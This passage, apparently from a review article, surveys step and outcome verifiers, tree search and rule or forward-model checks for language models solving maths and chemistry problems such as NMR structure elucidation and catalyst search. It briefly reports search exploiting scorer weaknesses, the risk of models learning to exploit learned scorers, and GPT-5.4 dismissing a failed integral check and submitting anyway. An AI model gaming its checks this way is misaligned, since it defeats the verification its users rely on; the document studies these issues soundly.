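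Theoretical results are more favourable to outcome labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They proved that if the training data cover the possible solutions well enough, learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. A polynomial factor can be large, though, so the theorem doesn't rule out that step labels meaningfully reduce the data needed.

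### Labelling steps without people

Step labels from people are expensive, particularly when the labellers need expert knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic rule that needs only the final answer to each training problem. A language model starts from a given step and completes the solution N times. If any completion reaches the right answer, the step's "hard" label is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The "soft" label is the share of completions that reach it:

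soft label = (completions with the right answer) / N.

In one GSM8K problem, a kennel has three German shepherds that each eat 5 kg of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kg, so the dogs need 147 kg a week. Suppose a solution includes food for only one bulldog, and the program samples eight completions from each step. The counts below are invented.

| Step | Completions reaching 147 | Hard label | Soft label |
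|---|---|---|---|
| The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The bulldogs eat 3 kg a day | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Together they eat 15 + 3 = 18 kg a day | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is wrong, but its hard label is "good" because one completion happened to include the second bulldog and reach the correct answer. Such errors become more common as N grows. If each completion has a 5% chance of reaching the correct answer after a wrong step, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with four completions, 34% with eight and 96% with 64.

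Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions, and less often with more. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of completions rose, but scorers trained on either kind performed about equally well.

On MATH, the automatic labels produced a better scorer than the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had released. There were four times as many automatic labels, and they described solutions from the same kind of model that the scorer would later judge, while the human labels described GPT-4's solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found the human labels largely ineffective for PaLM 2, a Google model, and switched to the automatic rule.

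A scorer trained on one model's mistakes may therefore miss another's. This could be a problem for K-MSE, which attaches the same scorer to any language model. The risk is lower than for these verifiers, because K-MSE's scorer takes only the molecule and the spectra as input, not the model's reasoning. But different language models may still propose different kinds of wrong molecule.

Newer work gets step labels from other sources. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes Monte Carlo tree search as the most effective way to produce them in bulk, since it can generate many labels from few problems. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases them on Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned step scorer with programmed checks, on the grounds that a learned scorer only predicts whether a step is right and a model can learn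 to exploit it.

### How a trained score guides a search

*Tree of Thoughts* got its scores by prompting GPT-4. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) argue that prompting fails when the model lacks the knowledge to judge a position, which is also the argument for K-MSE's scorer. They instead trained a value function, which is a language model with an extra output that predicts from an unfinished solution how well it will turn out. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and a target calculated from the actual results. Their value functions worked with language models of 125 million to 7 billion parameters and judged better than a prompted GPT-3.5.

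Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, trained a value model that measures progress as well as correctness. An unfinished solution starts with a value v of 0, and each step changes it by

w = (1 − v) / (m + 1) × (1 − 2r),

where m is the number of steps still needed, and r is 0 for a right step and 1 for a wrong one. The value can't fall below 0.

The kennel problem takes four steps: the shepherds' food, the bulldogs' food, the daily total and the weekly total. After a correct first step, three remain, so the value rises by 1/4 to 0.25. A correct second step adds 0.75 / 3 to reach 0.50, and two more correct steps bring it to 1. If the second step is wrong instead, three steps are still needed, so the value drops by 0.75 / 4 to about 0.06. The value model is trained to predict these numbers from the text of the partial solution.

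These predictions are the scores in a Monte Carlo tree search whose nodes hold partial solutions. Unlike K-MSE, which scores only complete molecules, the value model scores each new step as soon as the language model writes it, so the program can decide whether to pursue a branch before finishing a solution.

The finished trees also supply new training data. The program compares their final answers with the known ones, counts a step as right if at least one branch below it reaches the right answer, and retrains both models. The same score guides the search on one problem and permanently changes the models. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two roles. K-MSE uses its score only to guide the search.

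On MATH, with the same number of tokens for every method, search guided by the value model from the first round of training did not consistently beat voting. After further rounds of training, the search reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for voting, so its advantage depended on having a good scorer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the search on university science problems from SciBench. With GLM4, a large Chinese model, the search raised accuracy on the four chemistry sets by about 2 to 6 percentage points over a single step-by-step answer. With GPT-3.5, accuracy did not improve on two of the four sets, and Llama 2 13B hardly improved across the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues think that small models write individual steps too poorly for a complex search to help. The problems are textbook calculations, and no model scored above 29% on any chemistry set.

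### Verifiers that reason before scoring

The scorers described so far read a solution and output numbers, whereas a generative verifier writes an assessment before giving a verdict. For example, GenPRM, a process reward model described in *PRO-Step* (2026), writes an analysis of a step before labelling it correct or incorrect. The verifier used to train DeepSeekMath-V2 does much the same for whole proofs.

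When judging methyl propanoate against the Munich spectrum, such a verifier could write that the quartet at 4.14 ppm belongs to a CH2 group beside oxygen, but the CH2 in methyl propanoate is beside the C=O carbon, so the answer is wrong. K-MSE's scorer, if it worked as intended, would return only a low number. The written assessment shows the language model what to fix, and a program can sample several assessments and combine their verdicts.

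A generative verifier uses many more tokens than one that outputs a single number, though. Its reasons can also be false even when its verdict is right, which is why the DeepSeek group added its meta-verifier. A generative verifier needs the relevant knowledge as much as any other judge does.

Training doesn't guarantee a better judge than prompting. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests from 2024 in which process reward models typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. *BioPRM* (2026), which applies step checks to biology protocols, gives the known limits of learned verifiers as a reason to compare them with prompted critics. The 2024 results count most against trained scorers, but they come from mathematics, where a general model already has most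 of the knowledge it needs to find a mistake.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

A verifier that chooses among 256 answers will usually beat a single attempt, so it is more useful to compare it with other methods that use the same amount of computation. *SETS* (2025) describes a fair way to do this, which is to compare the accuracy of each method at its best settings for every compute budget. Most of the older studies simply gave every method the same number of solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

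| Study and test | Solutions per problem | Voting | Outcome scorer | Process scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, GSM8K | 96 | 77.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K, Llama 2 70B | 256 | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, MATH, Llama 2 70B | 256 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, MATH, DeepSeek 67B | 256 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, MATH, Mistral 7B after reinforcement learning | 256 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
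| Lightman and colleagues, US maths competitions | 100 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| Lightman and colleagues, US school chemistry exam | 100 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |

The process scorer beats voting in six of the seven rows, by 1.6 to 20.4 points. The outcome scorer, which is more like K-MSE's, loses to voting in three rows. These budgets exclude the verifier's own computation, which is considerable when the verifier is as large as the solver. K-MSE's scorer is so small that the omission would hardly matter.

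The process scorer in the chemistry row was trained only on mathematics, so some of its skill transferred to chemistry. But it beat voting by only five questions on a 60-question exam.

In the Mistral row, voting beat the scorer after reinforcement learning had improved the solver. Wang and colleagues think the scorer was no longer good enough to judge the solver's answers. They also found that using a small scorer to choose among a large model's solutions worked less well than voting. The same may apply to K-MSE, whose small scorer improved o1's results much less than GPT-4o's. A chemistry scorer can still help a much larger model if it has learned something about spectra that the larger model hasn't.

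Snell and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using PaLM 2 on MATH with up to 256 solutions per problem. Besides best-of-N, they tried beam search, which discards weak solutions early. With 16 candidates and a width of 4, for example, the model writes 16 first steps, the search keeps the four that the process scorer rates highest, and the model writes four continuations of each. They also tried lookahead search, which writes up to k further steps before scoring each candidate. This takes (k + 1) times as much compute, so lookahead search must use fewer candidates for a fair comparison.

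Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. Lookahead search, which Snell and colleagues regard as representative of Monte Carlo tree search with a fixed scorer, generally did worst for the same budget. This was partly because more intensive search found more solutions that exploited the scorer's weaknesses, such as very short ones with only one or two steps.

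The results also depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often PaLM 2 solved a problem unaided:

- On the easiest two-fifths of problems, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- On the next two-fifths, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.
- On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress.

K-MSE's smaller gain on o1 roughly fits this pattern, although its search has no lookahead to pay for.

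Snell and colleagues also compared self-refinement with independent attempts. Prompting alone had not produced useful revisions, so they trained PaLM 2 to revise its answers. The trained model still changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones at the next revision. When a verifier or a vote chose among all the answers in a chain of revisions, revising narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. Much of the harm from revision therefore comes from keeping the last answer, which K-MSE does not do.

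Accuracy on easy problems was highest when the model used all its computation on revisions, and on harder ones when it combined revisions with fresh attempts. Choosing the mix by difficulty beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 solutions instead of 256. But Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 solutions per problem and didn't count that computation, so the real saving would be smaller, or zero for a problem solved only once.

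### Why labels are cheaper in mathematics

Cobbe and colleagues' method samples 100 solutions to each of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, which gives about 750,000 labelled examples without human labelling. A program can label a proposed molecule just as easily, by exact match. But chemistry has a shortage of problems, because each one needs the spectra of a known molecule, which someone has to measure or simulate, while a maths problem needs only a question and an answer.

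Wrong answers are easy to generate once the spectra exist. Zhuang and colleagues could have asked GPT-4o-mini for several structures for each of their training molecules and trained the scorer to reject the wrong ones, as Cobbe and colleagues did with maths solutions. Many of those wrong structures would have been closer to the correct one than random compounds are. The Math-Shepherd rule could also work, by starting from a partial assignment of the peaks and counting how many completions reach the known molecule.

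Maths and chemistry also differ in the knowledge they require. Snell and colleagues chose MATH because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already knows the basic facts and only has to draw the right inferences. A maths scorer can therefore be useful just by noticing careless steps, but a chemistry scorer may also have to supply missing facts.

Process labels may also matter more in chemistry than they did on GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues expect outcome labels to be a weaker guide to good reasoning outside mathematics, where bad steps can still lead to a highly rated result. A model might assign half the peaks in a spectrum wrongly and still name the right molecule, for instance because the molecule is a common compound with that formula. An outcome scorer would learn to approve that answer, but a laboratory would have no reason to trust the same reasoning on a less familiar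 compound.

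## The case for rule checks and simulated spectra

Some researchers prefer to check answers with fixed rules or forward models because a chemist can trace the result to a particular fact, such as a missing carbon atom or a predicted signal in the wrong place, which isn't possible with a trained scorer's number. Rules need no training data, and most forward models need only molecules with their spectra, not examples of a language model's past mistakes.

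### Rule checks around a frozen model

Espejo Morales and colleagues built a program around a language model without training the model. The program converts the raw NMR signal into a spectrum, picks out the peaks and gives them to the model in an "evidence table", which the model may correct. The model then lists the groups of atoms that could explain the peaks, assembles candidate molecules, and calls the four checks on formula, unsaturation, proton integrals and numbers of distinct atoms. It also has reference documents with typical chemical shifts, but no worked examples or internet access.

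The table shows the percentage of first candidates that were right. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. They had the same raw files, similar instructions and a Python interpreter, but none of the chemistry tools.

| Solver | 236 teaching compounds | 15 small molecules | 34 drug-like molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks, Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 71.1 | 20.6 |
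| Rule checks, GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 66.7 | 7.8 |
| Rule checks, Qwen3.5-122B | 55.0 | 35.6 | 2.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.3 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 55.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Graduate students | – | 66.7 | – |

The lead over the graduate students is less than one molecule out of 15. The students scored higher, at 84.5% against 77.8% for Kimi K2.6, when a correct answer anywhere in the first five counted.

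Because the coding agents scored lower, Espejo Morales and colleagues conclude that the gains come partly from the environment they built, not just from the language model. That is probably right, but the environment includes the signal processing, the shift tables and the instructions as well as the checks, and they did not test the system without the checks. The coding agents had to process the raw instrument signal themselves, which alone could explain much of the gap.

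The choice of language model mattered at least as much. With the same checks, Kimi K2.6 beat Qwen3.5 by 26 points on the teaching compounds. On the drug-like molecules, GPT-5.4 with the checks did worse than Codex, which ran a newer model without them. Training on measured spectra is also a strong alternative where they exist. A specialised model by Alberts and colleagues reached 96.2% on 171 of the teaching compounds after fine-tuning on measured spectra.

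The checks add very little to the run time. Runs with Kimi K2.6 took about 21 minutes per teaching compound and over an hour per drug-like molecule, and the model itself accounted for at least 96% of that time.

### What the four checks can reject

Only the formula check and the count of distinct hydrogens and carbons test the candidate itself. The unsaturation check compares a number in the evidence table with the formula, and the integral check does the same with the total peak area. Both can reveal a misread spectrum, but neither depends on how the candidate's atoms connect. Every isomer passes the formula check, so only the count can reject one.

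That count works well when isomers differ in symmetry. Anthraquinone and phenanthrenequinone both have the formula C14H8O2 and three fused rings. Anthraquinone is more symmetrical, with four kinds of carbon and two of hydrogen, while phenanthrenequinone has seven kinds of carbon and four of hydrogen. GPT-5.4 used this difference to choose correctly between them. The count can't distinguish ethyl acetate from methyl propanoate, because it is the same for both.

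The integral check is also loose. It allows an error of one hydrogen, plus one more for every nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur atom in the formula, because hydrogens attached to those atoms may not show up in the spectrum. For the two esters, the allowed error is three hydrogens out of eight, even though neither ester has a hydrogen on an oxygen. For the heart drug diltiazem, C22H26N2O4S, it is eight out of 26.

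A finer rule would have fixed one of the failures that Espejo Morales and colleagues describe. The molecule was fenbufen, an anti-inflammatory drug with two benzene rings and an acid group at the end of a short chain. Kimi K2.6 found all the right fragments but put the acid group directly on a ring, and it ranked the right structure second. It had used a single range of 170 to 175 ppm for the carbon line of both kinds of acid. An acid on a chain gives a line at about 174 to 180 ppm and an acid on a ring gives one at about 167 to 172, so the measured line at 174 ppm points to an acid on a chain.

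Another failure is harder to fix with rules. In the spectrum of mCPBA, signal processing had lost the carbon line near 167 ppm that identifies the compound's unusual acid group. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 both gave the same wrong molecule, which has the right formula and unsaturation. The molecule failed the integral check, but GPT-5.4 attributed the mismatch to leftover solvent and water in the sample and submitted the answer anyway.

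So the language model decides whether a failed check counts, which brings back the weakness of self-critique. The program could enforce every check strictly, but it would reject correct answers whenever a sample contained stray solvent. The program also lets the model edit the evidence table that the checks rely on, so a model that misreads the spectrum can pass a check by making its reading match its answer.

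### Checking the reasoning by rule

Rules can also test the steps that lead to an answer, which process reward models do with a trained network. In *From Answers to States*, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark for this, ChemCoTBench-V2, with 5,620 problems about analysing and changing molecules and predicting reactions, though none about spectra. The model fills in a template in which every step has a name, a short explanation and a result that a program can test, such as a ring count or a SMILES string.

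Some of the tests need only chemistry software. For example, they check whether a SMILES string is valid, whether the atoms balance, or whether a molecule contains the fragment the model named. Other tests compare each step with a reference solution.

The eight models that Guo and colleagues tested often got the right answer even when some of their steps failed. When asked whether SMILES strings described the same molecule, the models were right 86.9% of the time, but all their steps agreed with the reference in only 29.9% of cases. In one reaction problem, Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the correct product after naming the wrong type of reaction.

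Passing the software tests is also weak evidence that the chemistry is right. When models ranked reaction conditions, 99.4% of their responses passed the tests that need no reference, but only 11.6% agreed with the reference.

The agreement figures probably understate how often the models reasoned well. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had the right answers when they wrote the reference solutions, and a model may reach an answer by another sound route. Guo and colleagues warn against treating agreement with the reference as a full test of a rationale. The scoring is also strict, because one wrong step fails the whole solution.

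One of their experiments suggests that rules could also supply facts before the model answers. With the template alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.3% of the SMILES comparisons and 42.0% of the questions about ring systems right. Both scores rose to 100% when the prompt also contained correct intermediate results, which suggests that those results nearly stated the answers. On other tasks, such as counting rings, the same kind of help made almost no difference.

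### Predicting the candidate's spectrum

A forward model can use the chemical shifts that the counting rules ignore. *NMR-Solver*, for example, ranks its candidates by how closely their simulated NMR spectra resemble the measured ones. This approach depends on accurate predictions, and the cleanest test of their accuracy comes from infrared and Raman spectra. Raman spectroscopy, like infrared, measures a molecule's vibrations, but it uses scattered light.

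*HARMONY* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts these spectra in two stages. Neural networks first estimate the molecule's vibrations using a simplified physical model. Another network, trained on measured spectra, then corrects the result for the conditions of the measurement. For example, the infrared frequency of adipic acid's C=O band is 1772 cm⁻¹ in a gas and 1692 cm⁻¹ in a solid, so no single prediction can match both. On 45 gas-phase spectra, the corrected predictions had an average similarity of 0.910 to the measurements, compared with 0.648 for a standard quantum-chemical calculation.

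Lu and colleagues then used the predictions to check answers. A separate model, Vib2Mol, proposed candidates from the spectrum and the formula, and the program chose the candidate whose predicted spectrum was closest to the measured one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on two collections of measured spectra, using the same candidates for both forward models.

| Forward model | NIST, infrared | SDBS, infrared and Raman |
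|---|---|---|
| SpecGNN (older) | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| HARMONY | 63.5 | 74.1 |

On the 1,215 NIST spectra, the better predictions led to 47 more correct identifications. Re-ranking with a poor forward model may be worse than not re-ranking at all. Vib2Mol's own first choice was right 60.7% of the time on NIST and 70.9% on SDBS. If those figures refer to the same candidates that SpecGNN re-ranked, as the order of the experiments suggests, the re-ranking slightly lowered accuracy.

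Lu and colleagues gave Codex Vib2Mol and HARMONY as tools so that it could propose and test new structures rather than being limited to a fixed list of candidates. With the tools, Codex reached 70.5% on NIST, compared with 53.8% without them and 65.3% for the best fixed procedure. The extra freedom also led to errors on SDBS, where Codex corrected 35 wrong answers but replaced 17 right ones with wrong ones.

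### Draft, simulate, compare and refine

MACROS, a system from August 2026, puts a forward model inside a loop. Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra*, built it from specialised networks instead of a general language model, and trained it on more than 100 million simulated spectra and 1.6 million measured ones. It repeats four steps:

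1. One network reads the spectra and drafts candidate molecules.
2. Another predicts the NMR and infrared spectra of each candidate.
3. A program compares these with the measured spectra and ranks the candidates.
4. The best candidates go back as a starting point to a third network, which writes improved versions.

The table gives the average fingerprint similarity to the true molecule for the first draft and the refined version. Xue and colleagues did no extra training for these datasets, though they may consider the first two, which are simulated, closer to the training data.

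| Dataset | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| QM9S | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| SimPubChem | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| NMRMind | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| NMRGym | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Natural products | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Metabolites | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Refinement helped on every dataset, but the loop also produces many more candidates than a single draft does, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the simulated spectra.

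The ranking is also partly a self-assessment, because it combines the infrared match with the drafting network's confidence in its own output. Given two candidates, the combined score puts the better one first about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true structure ranked in the top quarter in 52% of cases.

Xue and colleagues left the NMR match out of that combined score, apparently because it was high for nearly every candidate in their results, good or bad. The infrared match, by contrast, was strongly correlated with a candidate's similarity to the true molecule.

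### Why evidence used to propose an answer may check it poorly

Xue and colleagues suspect that the NMR match fails to separate the candidates because MACROS drafts its molecules mainly from the NMR spectra. If a network considers a thousand isomers and keeps the ten that best fit the NMR data, all ten will have a high NMR match. The remaining differences may be no larger than the forward model's errors, so ranking the ten by NMR again would mostly sort them by error. The infrared spectrum played little part in the choice, so a wrong molecule can still fail to match it.

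The way MACROS compares NMR spectra may add to the problem. It pairs the predicted peaks with the measured ones to minimize the total difference in shift. For example, the sample could be ethyl acetate and the candidate methyl propanoate, with shifts taken from Brown's teaching notes.

| Proton signal, by position | Ethyl acetate | Methyl propanoate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest shift | 1.26 ppm | 1.15 ppm | 0.11 |
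| Middle | 2.04 ppm | 2.32 ppm | 0.28 |
| Highest shift | 4.10 ppm | 3.67 ppm | 0.43 |

The wrong ester looks almost right because the average difference is only 0.27 ppm, and the MACROS forward model is itself off by 0.16 ppm on average for proton shifts. But the pairing is wrong, because it matches a quartet with a singlet. Pairing singlet with singlet and quartet with quartet would give an average difference of 1.17 ppm, and the wrong ester would clearly fail. Some of NMR's apparent weakness as a check may therefore come from how the spectra were compared.

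Other results from MACROS are also evidence against relying too heavily on infrared. Final accuracy fell only slightly without the infrared spectrum but severely without NMR. Refinement also improved the results on metabolites, for which MACROS had only NMR spectra. Either NMR still has some value as a check, or much of the ranking comes from the network's confidence.

Evidence should also be less useful for checking an answer when the proposer has already used it well. K-MSE's scorer was useful with GPT-4o-mini even though both read the same NMR spectra, probably because GPT-4o-mini made many obvious errors, more than a stronger proposer would make.

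Another drawback of reusing evidence is that a fault in the data distorts both the proposal and the check. In the mCPBA case, a forward model would have predicted a carbon line near 167 ppm for the right molecule. The processed spectrum no longer contained that line, so the comparison would have counted against the right answer.

The chemists Rowlands, Jonsson and colleagues, most of them at the drug company AstraZeneca, have reached a similar view about combining measurements. They work on automated structure verification, which scores a measured NMR spectrum against a predicted one. In *Towards automatically verifying chemical structures* (2025), they write that automated interpretation still accepts too many wrong structures and rejects too many right ones to replace a human reader. They extended the method to infrared spectra and used NMR and infrared together on 99 pairs of similar isomers.

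Fresh evidence can also come from the synthesis, because a chemist who made a compound usually knows the starting materials. Hu, Tubb and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation*, gave a trained network possible starting materials along with the NMR spectra, and the share of molecules it got right on the first attempt rose from 38.9% to 85.4%. This is close to a best case, because software had worked out the starting materials from the correct answer. Hu and colleagues used the starting materials to propose molecules, but a laboratory could instead withhold them at that stage and use them later to check whether a candidate could plausibly have formed from them.

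### Computed energies in catalyst search

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States moved from a model's own scores to outside predictions in another area of chemistry, the search for catalysts. A solid catalyst works by binding molecules to its surface, and the adsorption energy measures how strongly it binds them.

Sprueill, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Monte Carlo Thought Search*, had GPT-3 suggest catalysts. Each node of their search tree held a different prompt, for example one that added a demand for low cost. GPT-3 also supplied the score, by stating an adsorption energy for each molecule that the catalyst had to bind:

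R = the sum of |stated adsorption energy| over those molecules.

Tree search reached an average reward of 12.47 on one set of questions, against 9.91 for *Tree of Thoughts* and 2.04 for a single step-by-step answer. But the search selected prompts that made GPT-3 state large numbers, and the reward measures how large those numbers were, so the result doesn't show that the catalysts were better. The comparison also covered only 11 of the 130 questions, because Sprueill and colleagues couldn't get enough computing capacity. Two catalysis experts did prefer the search's answers to the step-by-step ones, which is better evidence. The team lists the reward as a limitation and suggests replacing it with simulations.

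Sprueill, Edwards and colleagues (2024) did much of this a year later in *CHEMREASONER*. The language model still supplies the ideas but no longer scores them. Instead, a program builds a three-dimensional model of each suggested metal or alloy with a molecule on its surface, and a neural network trained on quantum-chemical calculations estimates the adsorption energy.

For reactions with several steps, the score is based on the largest rise in energy along the way:

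r = −(the largest single rise on the route where that rise is smallest).

Suppose one route from carbon dioxide to methanol has energy rises of 0.3 and 0.9 electronvolts (eV), and another has rises of 0.6 and 0.5. The largest rises are 0.9 and 0.6, so the second route is easier and the catalyst scores −0.6.

With GPT-4, a single step-by-step answer earned an average reward of 0.37 on the questions about binding strength, and the best version of the search reached 2.36. For making methanol from carbon dioxide, one version ranked copper–zinc first, which is close to the industrial catalyst. This is reassuring, but the search didn't discover the combination, since GPT-4 had mentioned it in a sample answer before any search began.

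Sprueill and colleagues also compared some of the network's estimates with full quantum-chemical calculations. The table gives the adsorption energies in eV for two of the top-scoring alloys.

| Alloy and bound species | Neural network | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Copper–zinc, CO2 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Copper–zinc, CHOH | 0.55 | 5.95 |
| Copper–zinc, OCHO | 0.58 | 5.84 |
| Copper–zinc, methanol | −1.16 | 2.70 |
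| Copper–aluminium–zinc, CO2 | 0.27 | 6.82 |
| Copper–aluminium–zinc, CHOH | 0.61 | −1.82 |
| Copper–aluminium–zinc, OCHO | −0.13 | 2.82 |
| Copper–aluminium–zinc, methanol | −1.59 | −5.62 |

The two methods differ by 3.9 eV on average, and in half of the cases they give energies with opposite signs. Differences this large leave little reason to trust the ranking of these alloys. The network may not be the only source of the differences, because the program places the atoms of an alloy at random in a standard crystal pattern. Sprueill and colleagues think these unrealistic structures may have caused errors in the full calculations too.

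An outside prediction is not necessarily a reliable check, even when it rests on physics. Spectra predicted by forward models are easier to verify because a laboratory already has the measured spectrum and can compare every predicted peak with it. The predicted energy of a new catalyst can't be checked this way until someone makes the material and tests it.

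## Whether stronger language models can judge chemistry

Zhuang and colleagues tested only one language model as a judge, GPT-4o-mini, and its scores had a correlation of 0.03 with how close its molecules were to the right ones. But GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, and other chemists have had better results with larger models. It is therefore disputed whether language models in general judge chemistry badly, or only small and old ones.

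### How much NMR the K-MSE judge knew

A model that can't interpret a spectrum probably can't check whether a molecule matches it. In *NMR-Challenge for LLMs*, Sharlin, Agbere and colleagues gave seven models 115 exercises from a teaching website, with the measured peaks as text. The models answered with a compound's name, which software converted to SMILES, so they couldn't fail only because they wrote SMILES incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of exercises solved when the prompt included the molecular formula.

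| Model | Proton NMR | Proton and carbon NMR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 29 |
| o1-mini | 30 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 68 | 72 |
| o1 | 75 | 79 |

GPT-4o-mini was the worst of the seven models, so its failure as a judge is weak evidence of how the others would judge. o1 was much better than GPT-4o at the simplest check, which is whether an answer has the right formula. o1's most common wrong answer had the wrong formula on seven of the 115 problems, compared with 60 for GPT-4o.

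Sharlin and colleagues added about a page of guidance to the prompt, written by an NMR expert and covering typical shifts, peak sizes and splitting patterns, but it did not consistently improve any model's results. The weaker models' problem was therefore not just a lack of facts that a prompt could supply.

o1 beat the top quarter of 140 undergraduates by 13 to 19 percentage points, depending on the difficulty. Its mistakes were often the students' mistakes, such as putting a group in the wrong position on a benzene ring or turning an ester the wrong way round, which is how methyl propanoate differs from ethyl acetate. A judge with the same weaknesses would probably approve some of those errors.

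These tests measure how well models solve problems, not how well they judge answers. Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to confirm a fact before they can produce it, so a model that solves most NMR problems can probably check many answers too. But nobody has measured how well o1 judges K-MSE's candidates.

### Scoring synthesis routes

*Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) used language models only to judge answers that conventional software proposed, because the models analyse chemistry well but have trouble writing valid SMILES.

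In the first task, the program AiZynthFinder works backwards from a target molecule to materials a chemist can buy, and produces many possible routes. The chemist states a preference in words, such as forming the imidazole ring early. The language model then reads each route as a series of SMILES strings, comments on the reactions and scores how well the route fits the request.

To test the scores, Bran and colleagues wrote a script for each request. For the imidazole example, the script finds the reaction that forms the ring and gives more credit the earlier that reaction happens. They measured the correlation between each model's scores and the script's. GPT-4o-mini did no better than random choice, even on short routes. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, about equally well, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best.

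The models had trouble with long routes. On the most complex target, with routes of up to 50 reactions, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could pick out the suitable routes, and its scores were still far from ideal. The models tended to describe several reactions as a group, which made them miss details, and they lost track of where a reaction came in the sequence. Bran and colleagues partly blamed training that favours short, simple and optimistic answers. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was similarly lenient.

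Claude 3.7 Sonnet also picked out Robert Woodward's synthesis of strychnine from ten published routes when the request described Woodward's strategy. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the synthesis is famous and was probably in the model's training data.

The route scores measure whether a route meets a request, not whether it would work in a laboratory. The benchmark shows that a script can also check whether a route meets a request, but a language model does not need a new script for each one.

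### Scoring single reaction steps

The second task is a better test of chemical judgement. A reaction mechanism is the series of small electron movements that turns the starting materials into the products. Bran and colleagues broke 12 known mechanisms into 82 steps of two types. In an ionisation, one pair of shared electrons moves from a bond to one of the bonded atoms. In an attack, an atom uses a spare pair of electrons to form a bond with another atom that has room for them.

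At each step, the model received the starting materials, the products and the correct steps so far. It scored the right next step and five alternatives from 0 to 10, one at a time. The table shows how often the right step got the highest score, with ties counted as failures. The last column is the average over all 82 steps.

| Model | Worst reaction (%) | Best reaction (%) | All steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
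| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 70 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 70 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 80 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 95 | 65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 | 100 | 76 |

Picking one of the six options at random would succeed 17% of the time, and giving each option a random whole-number score would succeed only about 12% of the time because of ties. Even GPT-4o-mini beat both figures overall, and it chose correctly in at least half of the steps of the three easiest reactions. So GPT-4o-mini could judge some simple chemistry, even though its scores were useless in K-MSE.

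Good judgement of single steps doesn't guarantee a correct mechanism. In a reaction with 12 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked the right step highest 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, a program that always took the top-scoring step would get all 12 right only about 7% of the time. A search that keeps several options open would do better, but the benchmark didn't test one, since it always gave the model the correct earlier steps.

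### Re-ranking molecules with predicted spectra

The test closest to K-MSE's task comes from AstraZeneca. In *Enhancing molecular structure elucidation with reasoning-capable LLMs*, Priessner, Lewis and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose between candidate molecules after a forward model had predicted their spectra. The main evidence was HSQC, a two-dimensional NMR spectrum in which each peak gives the chemical shifts of a carbon atom and its attached hydrogen.

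1. The user supplies the spectra and a guess at the structure.
2. Three specialised models generate candidates. One works out how a chemist might make the guessed molecule and what else those ingredients could form, another makes variations on the guess, and the third proposes molecules from the spectra.
3. A forward model predicts each candidate's HSQC spectrum. A program pairs the predicted peaks with the measured ones, adds up the distances and keeps the five candidates with the smallest totals.
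4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares drawings of the five with the peak data and writes an assessment.
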